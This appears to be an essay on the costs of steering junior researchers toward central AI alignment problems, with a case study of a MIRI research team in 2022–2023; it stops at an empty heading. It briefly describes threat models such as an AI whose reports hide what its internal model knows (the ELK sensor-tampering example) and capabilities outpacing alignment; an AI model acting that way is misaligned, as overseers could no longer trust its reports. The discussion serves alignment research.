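# The costs of steering junior researchers toward the central problems of AI alignment

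## The advice to work on the central problem, and the reasons for it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, because if a very capable system had the wrong aims, nobody might be able to correct it. The field is young and has no agreed list of open problems, and no test can show whether a method will still work on systems that nobody has built. Newcomers therefore have to choose a problem, often with a mentor's help, before anyone can demonstrate which problems matter.

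Some mentors tell newcomers to skip the doable projects and work on whatever problem determines whether very capable AI will be safe. People who take that advice may spend months stuck, with little to show an employer or a funder, and some become discouraged.

### Kinds of problem

Alignment research is broadly either empirical or conceptual. Empirical researchers run experiments on AI systems, while conceptual researchers work without experiments, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of conceptual research, seek a mathematical account of goal-directed agents. For example, they study what it means for something to have a goal, or to reason about a world that includes itself.

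A central problem is one that a mentor believes people must solve before they can make very capable AI safe. Mentors also call it "the core" or "the hard part". The definition refers to the mentor's belief because mentors disagree about which problems are central. A standard example is eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set out in 2021. An AI system might guard a diamond in a vault and predict what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same. The system's internal model may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the people who train the system see only the footage. The problem is to train the system to report what its model contains when the trainers cannot tell a true report from one that merely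 matches the footage.

A tractable problem is one on which a competent newcomer can expect a definite result within weeks or months. For example, a student might record a freely available language model's internal activity as it processes true and false sentences, then fit a simple classifier (a "probe") to see whether that activity distinguishes the two. She will have an answer, positive or negative, by the end of the summer. The project is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but she can check the probe only on sentences whose truth she already knows, while ELK is about cases that nobody can check. This is what a mentor means by telling her that the probe misses the hard part.

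The probe study also gives her legible output, meaning work that someone outside the project can recognise and judge, such as a paper, a proof, code or a clear report. Three months on ELK may give her a much better understanding of why the obvious proposals fail, but leave her with notes that only she can follow.

Whether a problem is central is separate from whether it is conceptual. Proving a small lemma inside a mentor's existing framework, for example, is conceptual work, but it is tractable and need not address a central problem. In practice, though, mentors who press newcomers to work on the central problems mostly push them toward conceptual research, where the costs are largest.

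### How mentors steer

Steering is anything a mentor does to influence a junior researcher's choice of problem. The simplest way is to recommend one. A mentor can also reject a newcomer's modest proposal on the grounds that it would make no difference even if it worked. In a fellowship (a funded training programme, usually of some months, that pairs newcomers with mentors), a mentor can steer earlier and less visibly by admitting only applicants who already want to attack the central problem, or who seem able to. Finally, a mentor can withhold concrete tasks, giving a newcomer who hoped for a first assignment a broad question instead and expecting him to work out a direction alone. Mentors who do this reason that nobody yet knows how to divide the central problem into assignments, so a person who can only carry out assignments will be no use on it.

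A recommendation at least gives the newcomer a problem to work on, while rejection takes a project away and may not replace it. A mentor who combines rejection with withholding tells the newcomer little beyond what not to do.

### The case for steering

The first reason for the advice is that if running a very capable AI safely depends on solving a handful of problems, and nobody has solved them by the time such a system arrives, good work on other problems will have made little difference. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a specific version of this worry in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). He expects that at some point in development a system will become generally capable, and its abilities will generalize widely while its alignment generalizes much less well. Many of the properties that had kept it safe would then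 break. He calls this the "sharp left turn". If he is right, safety results about present-day models may stop holding just when people come to depend on them. Soares reviewed a range of then-current research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects this difficulty.

If he is also right that the central problem is neglected, one more person working on it is worth more than one more person working elsewhere. Even if a mentor says nothing, grants, jobs and the pleasure of seeing an experiment run draw newcomers toward tractable work. On this view, a mentor who steers them toward the central problem is counteracting those influences.

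There is also an argument for starting on the central problem early. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has spent about a decade on the hard problem and has mentored others in it. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), he observes that people often go for years without questioning assumptions, even when doing so would change what they wanted to think about. By then they have built their research on those assumptions. A mentor who lets a student begin somewhere comfortable, meaning to redirect her later, may never do so.

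The last step in the argument compares what the field gains with what it loses. Suppose that mentors steer fifty newcomers toward the central problem, and that one of them finds a way into it while the other forty-nine get nowhere. Suppose too that all fifty would otherwise have written competent papers with no effect on whether advanced AI turns out safe. Then the field has lost nothing important, and it has gained one person with some grasp of the most important problem. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it is a strong one if the suppositions hold. But it counts only the field's gains and losses, and leaves out what the forty-nine have lost, which is a good deal.

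### Streetlighting and the flinch

The best-known recent complaint that the field has turned away from the central problems is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (December 2024). Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has tried to train newcomers, claims that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists are "streetlighting", the critics' name for choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on, whether or not they matter. He opens with the old joke behind the name, in which a drunk loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

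He takes this as given rather than trying to prove it, because he says a proper argument would have to go through every researcher's reasons one by one and would run to hundreds of pages. He refers doubters to earlier posts, including the one by Soares. He then tries to explain how the situation came about. Part of his explanation is selection, since people with visible results keep going and keep their funding. The other part is a mental process in individual newcomers that he calls "flinching away".

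Wentworth illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Carol, who has started to dig into ELK. She notices how serious the problem of sensor tampering is. In extreme cases tampering makes a failure undetectable, so she can no longer try something, see what went wrong and fix it. She also cannot easily validate a proposed solution, and the signal she might have used for training may be gone. She briefly wonders whether anyone could tackle the problem without relying on accurate sensor feedback at all. Wentworth says this is the first time Carol has thought about the real core of ELK. She sees no place to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier without deciding to.

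Carol finds her reasons after she has flinched. She may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it. She may say that she never meant to solve the whole problem and hopes the easier version will be useful at the margin, or that her work is for near-term AI, which will help with the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she gives no reason at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful and that is encouragement enough. He thinks the flinch itself has to be addressed, and that arguing with any of these rationalisations is a waste of effort because a person who loses one will promptly find another.

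This is a reason for steering that the argument from importance doesn't provide. If Carol left the problem because she had considered it and decided her time was better spent elsewhere, a mentor could simply discuss that decision with her. If she left by reflex, it makes more sense to bring her back to the problem and keep her on it until she sees something. The mentor is then asking her to spend weeks or months, rather than a few seconds, having no idea what to do.

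The flinch is plausible as something that happens to people, but Wentworth does not offer the evidence needed to show that it explains why most of the field works on what it does. Carol is invented, and Wentworth says openly that he is speculating about other people's thoughts, that they would call his account unfair, and that from their side it is. Two of the reasons he lists as rationalisations, that partial progress helps and that earlier AI systems may help to align later ones, are strategies that a researcher could hold after careful thought. If we assume in advance that they are rationalisations, we cannot distinguish Carol from a colleague who studied the same problem for a month and made the same choice on the merits.

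Wentworth's remedy also supports steering less than one might expect, because he would mainly recruit different people. In his experience, physicists tend to see ways into the problem at once, and he doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. His view implies that a mentor who directs an ordinary science graduate to the central problem and then waits should not expect much progress.

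### An adviser who names the price

Unlike most defences of this advice, Benson-Tilsen's post of November 2025 describes the drawbacks of following it. He writes that the most important problems in alignment tend to be illegible and much harder, and that people who work on them can expect less funding and mentorship, fewer research positions and fewer collaborators. He suggests doing some more legible work on the side and keeping a way to back out, and he warns against unnecessary sacrifices. He also tells readers that they may refuse. He would rather hear someone say "I don't want to pay that really high price" than see them take a loosely related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard part.

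He does not urge people to join. He thinks stopping AI capabilities research is more important, and he considers human intelligence amplification a better investment than alignment work. The post is for people who have already said they want to help with the technical problem.

He sets them a demanding programme. He advises beginners to play what he calls the Builder/Breaker game, which means drawing up a complete proposal for a safe and useful AGI and then finding the fundamental reason why it cannot work. He recommends breaking about five proposals, doing something else for a while, and then returning to invent and break a few more. He prefers complete proposals to components because someone who studies only components never learns to notice when a plan moves its difficulty from one part to another. He does not think beginners can learn what the problems are by reading, since no one has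 written an adequate list. In his view, people who stay with the pleasant empirical and mathematical questions will be doing ordinary science, which he admires but believes is too slow.

The notes to mentors near the end describe the withholding of tasks about as clearly as anyone has. With very motivated and active mentees, Benson-Tilsen suggests trying advice that is firm but as abstract as possible, much as a bouldering coach might tell a climber to try many more different methods instead of telling her where to put her foot. This leaves the mentee room to find ways of thinking that the mentor does not have, while still speeding her up. Benson-Tilsen also advises mentors generally not to tell a mentee to defer to a particular person on a key question, because she will learn to defer.

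The restriction to very motivated and active mentees matters a great deal, because a general hint is useful only to someone who has attempts to apply it to. The bouldering coach's climber is already falling off the wall and trying again, but a newcomer who has not managed a first attempt gains nothing from being told to vary her attempts. Benson-Tilsen does not say that the method suits such a newcomer. He also says that he wrote the post in a day, without evidence or justification, and that he does not know how well his own mentoring worked. The post is therefore good evidence that a committed advocate of the hard problems thinks working on them demands a lot, but not evidence of how often that work produces results.

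### The reply from tractability

The strongest published objections to Wentworth's post appear below it. Users of LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this discussion, score older posts each year. In January 2026 the organisers used *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* to ask for more thorough, and especially more critical, reviews of the leading posts. Three reviews of Wentworth's post are relevant to the dispute.

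One reviewer gave Wentworth's post −4 points and repeated their own argument from a year earlier that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The reviewer grants that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. But the reviewer argues that most work in most fields is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway, so expecting better of alignment holds it to a very high standard. The reviewer reads about four-fifths of the post as Wentworth, who favours physics-style theory, complaining that the average researcher's taste differs from his.

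A researcher's expected contribution is roughly the value of solving a problem times her chance of making progress on it, so tractability matters as well as importance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the central problem is worth 100 and her chance is one in a thousand, while a lesser problem is worth 1 and her chance is one in two. Her expected contributions are 0.1 and 0.5, so she should take the lesser problem, and doing so would not be flinching from the harder one. The two sides disagree about how much the easier projects are worth. Wentworth holds that the typical easy project makes no progress on any probable bottleneck, which would make its expected contribution zero or close to it, however tractable it is. The reviewer thinks that many such projects are worth something. Both accept that the projects are easy, so pointing this out can't settle the disagreement.

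Some critics go further and expect the easy-looking work to lead to the solution. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that basically all progress in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that he expects the alignment of such systems to go the same way. He praised ELK as a useful conceptual contribution but was very sceptical of its inventor's later attempt to reach alignment through mathematical proof. If Aschenbrenner is right, a mentor who steers a newcomer away from experiments is steering her away from the work most likely to solve the problem. Steering of any kind is also difficult because theorists disagree about which parts of the problem are hard, so a newcomer who follows one confident mentor may spend her year on something that another equally confident mentor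 considers irrelevant.

A second reviewer gave the post +4 and found both the streetlighting description and the flinching model insightful, but objected to the assumption that good work must start from the big problem and reason backwards. The reviewer holds that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, "if those are well-developed enough". Junior researchers come to a mentor to acquire that taste, so the review defends an experienced researcher's freedom better than a beginner's. The third reviewer dismissed the whole exercise as "armchair psychologizing" about opponents and saw nothing interesting in a proposal to recruit smarter people. The charge of psychologizing is fair as a comment on the evidence for the flinch, but it doesn't address which problems matter.

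### What the costs can show

A newcomer's bad year is not evidence about whether the central problems are as central as these mentors believe, because that is a question about AI. Soares could be right about the sharp left turn even if every student who ever worked on it ended up miserable and unemployed, and if he is wrong, even a student who enjoyed the work spent her time on the wrong thing. The size of the costs therefore doesn't show whether the advice is correct, and Benson-Tilsen still gives the advice while accepting that all the costs are real.

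The costs do matter in deciding whom a mentor should steer, what warning he owes them, and who should bear the loss when a gamble taken on everyone's behalf fails. They can also count against steering even judged only by its own aim. The arithmetic of the fifty newcomers assumed that steering produces the one who succeeds. If steering mostly drives people out of the field before they have learned how to do research, that one may be among those who left.

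## A documented case: six junior researchers at MIRI, 2022–2023

From September 2022 to September 2023, Soares mentored a small group of junior researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as they worked on the difficulty he thinks the field neglects. Most of what outsiders know about that year comes from an online conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Two interviewers, writing under their forum names, questioned Kwa, a member of the team, as the project was ending. Three of his teammates then joined in and partly contradicted him, and Soares also replied.

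### The set-up

Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa started the project. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS, an alignment fellowship, around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, but nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many of them had done no research beyond MATS. Soares mentored them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six.

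Kwa joined because Hebbar impressed him and because he thought Hebbar's collaboration with Soares was worth trying, though unlikely to succeed. He thought everyone who studied cognition might be doing it wrong, and that a team that did it properly could get at least a fifth of the way to an aligned AGI. He also thought Soares might have noticed ways for alignment to fail that others were neglecting. The team might at least write a clear account of Soares's views, which Kwa thought Soares communicated badly, or its members might become better researchers by working with him. Kwa says the hope of becoming better researchers came closest to being realized. The Alignment Research Center turned out to be already thinking about the failures Kwa thought others might be neglecting.

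The steering came from who wanted to join and from what Soares declined to give them once they had, not from anyone talking the six out of a comfortable project.

### From the sharp left turn to idealised agents

The team's first goal was to "characterize the sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities advance further than its alignment. After working on it for a year, Kwa no longer considered it a well-defined failure. He separated the observation that capabilities sometimes generalize farther than alignment under certain conditions, such as when the system has internal feedback or when only a shallow overseer enforces its alignment, from the claim that practical AGI designs will very probably meet such conditions. Alignment is then harder if general ability, dangerous ability and whatever breaks the safety properties all appear at the same time.

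Barnett remembers that they began by taking existing alignment proposals, asking how each would break, and looking for ways around the failure. They had some hope of writing an equivalent of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential earlier paper that carefully described a different failure, but they never did. Kwa did come to find Soares's original post on the sharp left turn perfectly natural, after once finding it vague and confusing, although he put the chance that it was basically true below 80 per cent.

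Next they tried to understand how Soares saw the problem. This led them to study cognition, because Soares (or "Straw-Nate", Barnett's name for his reconstruction of him) holds that nobody can foresee the failures without understanding how minds work. By the end they were focusing on idealised consequentialist thinking, or how a perfect planner would choose actions for their outcomes. For most of the year the team would take up a problem, realise that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandon it after a few days or a few months. One of these attempts involved symbolic reasoning, the older tradition in AI. They wrote a solver for logic puzzles from scratch and read a few papers, but Kwa still had no good idea why most earlier efforts of that kind had failed.

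Soares was trying to teach them deconfusion, which means turning a vague puzzle into concepts clear enough to state a definite problem. As Kwa describes the method, the researcher finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. The team practiced on free will, using the example of Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. Asher felt able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have. Kwa thought this was a muddle about the word "could" and felt no urge to go further. He thought he got better at examining intuitions he already had, but he never learned to come up with a promising pair. When teammates tried to share theirs, the intuitions seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable.

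Gillen gave an example of the method going well. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means. He started with an agent whose picture of the world is a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, because such an agent can sometimes replace a crude part of its picture with a detailed one and leave the goal alone. Barnett pointed out that this agent apparently couldn't plan to gather evidence. They worked through small examples and changed the model until the agent seemed able to, but found that it now had to model its own future planning. They tried more patches, and each had its own faults.

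That led them unintentionally to the questions behind some of MIRI's older theory: how an agent can reason about its own later reasoning, and how it can be uncertain about mathematics. Gillen respected that theory much more afterward. He says that the episode was typical, that it produced nothing new to other people, and that plenty of problems remained unpatched. A supervisor watching him might well have been pleased, though an outsider would have found no results.

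### Five verdicts

Kwa, Gillen and Barnett all thought the project's output fell short, though they disagree about what the year was worth to them. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output, Barnett was disappointed at how little progress they made on the problems themselves, and Gillen said the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

Kwa said he had learned to think more concretely about cognition and had a much better view of the alignment problem than a year earlier, though he added that the whole field had gained more concrete directions in that time. But he said the project produced too few concrete problems and had no clear route to practical effect, and that the team severely lacked feedback. He felt they learned very little from the directions they abandoned. Around March 2023 he realised that the concrete problems were missing, and he went down to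 quarter time. He thought Soares could probably have won him over on about a third of their disagreements, but he did not dare raise them all because he expected Soares to despair and stop talking to him.

Gillen wanted to push back on the mood of Kwa's account. He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, and he called Soares's recent months of guidance on research method incredibly valuable. Soares would point out where the team's research was going wrong and teach them how to spot similar mistakes. Gillen found Kwa's complaint about concrete problems odd because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was much of the skill they had come to learn. Kwa answered that a learner should succeed at least half the time, that they were nowhere near that rate, and that working this way was also less fun.

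Barnett placed himself between the two. He thought the team had often lost several months at a time on work that Soares did not consider promising, and that this was avoidable. But he also felt much less of an idiot about alignment than he had a year before, and could now see why a proposal would break. Hebbar, who wrote only a few lines, was still working with some excitement on a direction he had begun around the end of June and would not have found without Soares. It was nowhere near a formal problem, but he found it concrete enough. He suggested that he was more comfortable than Kwa with a problem that depends on an intuition, and that someone may understand the intuition well enough to work with it but be unable to explain it to others.

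Lucassen took no part in the conversation but wrote his own account, *Retrospective: 12 (sic) Months Since MIRI*, which he reposted on LessWrong fifteen months after his time at MIRI. He summarises MIRI's traditional position as being that its own research is hard and terrible, but that everyone else's has no real chance of making AI safe. After a year there, he certainly agreed with the first claim but was not yet convinced of the second.

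Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Barnett describes something of a step change around June 2023, when the team came to understand what Soares wanted from them and began to learn specific research methods, though he thinks it came too late. Gillen had arrived in May, and Hebbar's direction dates from late June. Kwa had gone to quarter time in March, so he worked full time during the months Barnett regrets but only part time during those Gillen praises. He also says he had fewer meetings with Soares than Hebbar and Gillen did. But Kwa's reduced hours may not fully explain the difference, because people who take to this kind of work are more likely to stay full time. Hebbar's remark about temperament also suggests that another six months might not have helped Kwa.

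### Soares's reply

The participants wrote the conversation without Soares and contacted him afterwards. In his reply, which Bird Concept and colleagues print at the end, he cautions that he had only skimmed the conversation and says it lacked context. As he remembers it, Hebbar asked him about some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn. Soares was not convinced by the arguments, but found them more concrete than what he usually saw. Hebbar proposed that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to give money but reluctant to give much of his own attention, so they agreed that his attention would be intermittent and gave it what he calls a "sad/grudging shot". He thinks those terms explain much of what looks like carelessness in Kwa's account.

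Soares also remembered the argument over concrete problems differently. He recalled Kwa repeatedly asking how to learn these abstract skills by studying the insides of a small language model. He recalled answering that it would be nice if that worked, that he didn't see how it could, and that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn. If Soares had seen a way to solve alignment with such experiments, he would have been running them himself.

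In Kwa's version, he asked Soares what research outside the main direction Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. One was to get a system whose workings people can inspect to solve Winograd schemas, sentences where telling what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on them part-time for some months and made almost no progress. When he asked Soares for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either idea and had only thought they might not be totally useless if Kwa was excited by them. The two versions are compatible. Soares thought he was telling Kwa to follow his own curiosity, but Kwa wanted direction and took it as a recommendation.

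The same misunderstanding persisted throughout the project. Soares objected that his were not the hopes "nominally driving this operation", while Kwa had said that the entire point was to understand Soares's style and bet on it. Each thought the other was the reason for the project, so nobody was in charge of its direction. Barnett recalls that Soares later seemed to believe the goal from the beginning had been to understand cognition. Barnett didn't remember that, and thought the team would have chosen better early work if they had known. He guessed that Soares had kept quiet either to test whether they would find good directions by themselves or because he thinks telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett found the test partly fair, but pointed out that people sometimes do what they are told.

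The reply shows that Soares did not promise more than he gave, but not that the arrangement was good for people with a year of research experience.

### Separating the causes

At least five things went wrong together that year, and some of them made others worse. People could therefore cite the year as proof that the central problems ruin beginners, or blame everything except the problem, depending on whether they oppose or favor such work.

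The problem was itself hard. According to Kwa, an approach is useless unless it is both tractable and relevant, and approaches that are both are unusually hard to find in this domain. He had heard that researchers at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety, used much the same method on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Theorems implied that this inference was impossible, yet people do it all the time by watching each other. The CHAI researchers got through the confused stage fairly quickly and went on to ordinary theory and experiments, which the MIRI team never did. Kwa did not know the details, but guessed that the CHAI problem was simpler. If he is right, the method can work, but this team applied it to a problem that was too hard for them.

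Inexperience made the difficulty worse. Kwa wished somebody on the project had done more research before, and said he now truly believed that general research experience is real. He also thought they should have engaged more with the existing literature on symbolic reasoning. Gillen agreed that more experience would have helped, but said this is always true. He said he had wasted time on irrelevant papers when he should have worked from scratch.

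The long gaps between meetings with Soares did more harm than the limited hours. He met with the team four hours a day for five days, once every six weeks, which averages more than three hours a week, an amount many doctoral students would envy. One participant in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* (2023), the thread to which the forum's moderators moved the comments on Soares's manner, put the total at over 200 hours. But if the team took a wrong turn the day after Soares left, five weeks could pass before he saw it, and two such turns in a row would use up most of a season. This fits Barnett's lost months. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him.

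The team also worked under secrecy rules. Soares thought that his way of thinking might help people build more capable AI as well as align it, and that if the team talked freely, it could spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. Members needed his approval to share ideas that came from him outside the group. They could share their own ideas at their discretion, but because they had absorbed his mindset, they could hardly say which ideas were purely their own, and they mostly shared nothing. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team, reasoning that good researchers would manage without them and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa thought that being stuck was a reason for less secrecy, since the team had little that was dangerous to leak and needed the mentoring more. Gillen found the rules basically reasonable.

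The secrecy delayed outside criticism of the research by months. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher outside MIRI, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem, which the team could have heard about in the first autumn, was that their ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists for much easy progress to remain.

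The team also had trouble communicating with Soares, a problem that could arise just as easily with a mentor of more tractable projects. Kwa says that Soares would state very unobvious views as plain facts, with little explanation, and became visibly sad when he thought someone had misunderstood. In the related discussion, Barnett adds that conversations with Soares often did not feel safe, and that a member who asked a confused question might get a rant that left him feeling dumb for asking. Fear of asking such questions was harmful because the work consisted largely of finding out which questions were confused. Gillen, who called himself unusually compatible with Soares's style, found him roughly as respectful as Kwa, but still estimated that poor communication had slowed the project by a factor of two. Soares wrote that his difficulty with this team came from a kind of conversation that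 caused him despair rather than anger. Lisa Thiergart, who became MIRI's research manager, later reported that Soares was managing no staff, and that anyone who wanted to work under him would first hear from people who had.

Because all five factors were present for the whole year, nobody can tell how much the choice of problem contributed, and there was no similar team with a tractable problem for comparison. The members were also far from typical newcomers. They had sought out this mentor knowing that it was a gamble, and Hebbar had picked friends. The case shows that able, motivated and funded people can spend a year on a central problem and end it with no research that they consider impressive, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The comparison within the team is more informative, because Gillen and Kwa had the same problem, mentor and rules, and one found the experience strongly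 positive while the other found it frustrating.

The reports of learning also need some caution, because nobody tested whether Barnett's judgment had improved. Part of his evidence is that he can now put on his "Nate-hat" and see why a proposal fails. That shows he has learned to predict Soares, which improves his judgment only to the extent that Soares is right. Barnett seems to have recognized this problem, since he said he was stepping back to work out what he actually believed.

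### What the six did next

Lucassen had the hardest autumn. He gave himself until the end of September to decide whether MIRI was right about everyone else's research, then carried on for two months past the deadline, getting less and less done. He avoided people because he was embarrassed by his lack of progress, and he began to dread sitting down at his desk. Eventually he stopped trying to decide and applied for whatever training was on offer. In January 2024 he went to London for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering. Explaining his half-formed ideas to other participants led him to an experiment relevant to the question he had failed to settle by thinking.

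He built a working prototype in a weekend of coding with a researcher from Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. *Retrospective: 12 (sic) Months Since MIRI* describes how he then led two rounds of student projects and took a job in AI security at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. He also noticed that he had been left with "a bit of an allergy" to sitting down and thinking about a question, which made him a worse project leader because much of the job was thinking.

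Kwa looked for projects with better feedback. In November 2023 he began a public diary, *Thomas Kwa's research journal*. He had half a dozen projects under way, most of them on the inner workings of neural networks. In one he was trying to make a Go program play the worst possible move. Early results looked promising until he plotted the moves and found that the program was just playing in a corner. He was annoyed not to have checked sooner, but he knew his next step was to ban moves near the edge and train again. He had rarely learned so much from a direction he abandoned at MIRI. He also applied to MATS that month, and two of the five mentors he chose accepted him.

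Kwa later moved to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He worked there on time horizons, which measure a system's ability by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. This problem is very different from "characterize the sharp left turn", because the researcher can collect the tasks, time people doing them, run the models and fit a line. By September 2026 Kwa was on the technical staff of OpenAI. The team had kept its work secret so that OpenAI would not learn anything useful from it.

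In September 2023, Gillen planned to keep working on the conceptual problems because they still seemed neglected. He meant to practise on similar but easier ones, partly to test whether he was good enough or should give up. Barnett was wondering whether the technical side was so hard that even someone who accepted MIRI's whole view should turn to communications and politics. That November, Kwa was helping them both finish an argument left over from the project, that training is very likely to produce systems that pursue wrong goals of their own. Gillen and Barnett made much the same argument in a long essay published in January 2024, *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, so the year produced something outsiders could read and judge. Barnett went on to MIRI's technical governance team. Hebbar joined Redwood Research,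 which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Larsen turned to policy and forecasting and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

Soares had also changed his mind about the enterprise. According to a footnote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, think people are not yet intelligent enough to be trying to solve technical alignment and should work on enhancing human cognition instead.

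## How newcomers get stuck without a next step

A newcomer can get stuck on a central problem even without the unusual mentor, secrecy rules and five-week gaps between visits that the MIRI team had. It can start with one reasonable conversation about a project.

### From a rejected project to no project

Suppose a student proposes the probe study as a way into eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Her mentor tells her that it misses the hard part, and he is right, so she drops it. Next she tries to prove that some training method always makes a system report honestly. Such a proof would matter, but she can't find a definition of honest reporting that lets her prove anything, and after a month she has no theorem and no plan for getting one. She then assumes that nobody ever tampers with the sensors. This makes the proofs easy, but her mentor points out that it excludes sensor tampering, the problem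 she needed to solve.

She could do the probe and the easy proofs, but they were irrelevant to her problem. The general theorem was relevant but intractable. She needs an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and most approaches are not. Researchers elsewhere usually get unstuck by accepting less relevant work, which her mentor has ruled out. Based on dozens of conversations at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that the average author there would give up on such a problem and do something else that would yield a paper.

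She also learns little from her failures about what to try next. If a probe does badly, she can train it on more data or on another part of the model and see whether the score rises. When she can't prove the general theorem, the theorem may be false, her definition may be wrong, or she may not be good enough at proofs, and she can't tell which. When her mentor rejects the easy proofs, she learns that one assumption is not allowed, but not which assumption would be. Kwa thought this difficulty was not limited to beginners. The problem people need to solve may be easier than the general one, but they don't know which simplifications to make, and finding out may take theory that does not exist yet or more knowledge of how AGI will work.

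Johannes C. Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, wrote that his main difficulty was getting people to seriously try. He was commenting on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a funding proposal for a seminar on the central problems. When they got stuck, some people drifted to a tractable problem of no consequence, and others went off to study mathematics or read a senior theorist's collected work. Linear algebra might be hard, he wrote, "but at least the path is clear". Mayer regards this as a form of escape, which may be too severe. A student who can't define honest reporting might really need more mathematics, though she will find it hard to know whether she is preparing for the problem or avoiding it.

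### An illustrative calculation

A capable person could spend a year this way. As an invented example, suppose each line of research she tries has a 1/5 chance of being tractable and, independently, a 1/5 chance of being relevant. The chance that it is both is 1/25. If she needs a month to check each line, she will take 25 months on average to find one that is both. The chance that she finds none in a year is (24/25)¹², or about 61 per cent.

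If mentoring raises each chance to 2/5, a line passes with chance 4/25, the average wait falls to about 6 months, and the risk of an empty year falls to about 12 per cent. Because the chances multiply, a mentor who improves both helps far more than one who improves only the newcomer's sense of what is relevant.

| Invented assumption | Chance that a line passes | Average wait | Chance of an empty year |
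|---|---|---|---|
| Both chances 1/5 | 1/25 | 25 months | 61% |
| One chance raised to 2/5 | 2/25 | 12.5 months | 37% |
| Both chances raised to 2/5 | 4/25 | about 6 months | 12% |
| Relevant 1/5, but only 1/10 of relevant lines tractable | 1/50 | 50 months | 78% |

The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, so the last row drops it. Other researchers have had years to take up the lines that are both relevant and easy, so a relevant line that remains is likely to be harder than average. Relevance and ease may also conflict by nature. ELK is central largely because it concerns cases that nobody can check, which also makes her ideas about it hard to test.

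Successive lines of research are not independent either. If she has misunderstood the problem, she will probably carry the misunderstanding into the next line. But she may also learn as she goes, which would raise her chances from month to month. Defenders of steering are counting on this improvement, which the calculation leaves out. Its size depends on how much she learns from each failed line.

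### Objections come faster than ideas

Newcomers do seem to learn how to object. Finding flaws is easier than making a good proposal, which has to survive every objection, because a single fatal flaw is enough to sink a proposal. The same objection can also be used against many proposals. Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that two concerns kept coming up during his year and, he thought, killed a number of proposals. One was whether a system's concepts will keep the meanings its designers want. The other was what happens when a system reflects on its own thinking, since it might rebuild all its concepts or invent a new branch of moral philosophy that changes its priorities. Someone who has learned these concerns can raise them within a minute against almost any plan, including her own. Kwa considers them important, but thinks that solving the full problem in spite of them is out of reach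 for now.

If a mentor mostly responds to projects by explaining why they fail, his student gets much more practice at predicting objections than at having ideas. She may begin to discard ideas before writing them down. That saves time when the ideas are bad, but then she rarely works on one long enough to find something her mentor had not foreseen.

There is still a good case for learning to object. Benson-Tilsen, commenting on AFFINE's proposal, wanted the organisers to favour applicants who understand that a plausible hypothesis may be wrong, and that they could have found this out quickly by trying to break it. Nobody can observe the very capable minds that the research is about, so he thinks researchers have to create their own feedback by reasoning. Richard Ngo, who wrote the curriculum for a well-known introductory course on AI safety, also supported the seminar but worried about its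 mood. He thinks persuading people that alignment is hard is often counterproductive, because people bent on solving an extremely difficult problem struggle to think of promising directions. He would rather they learned why alignment is interesting. Ngo's worry was about how people come up with a hypothesis, which they need to do before they can use Benson-Tilsen's advice.

### Refine

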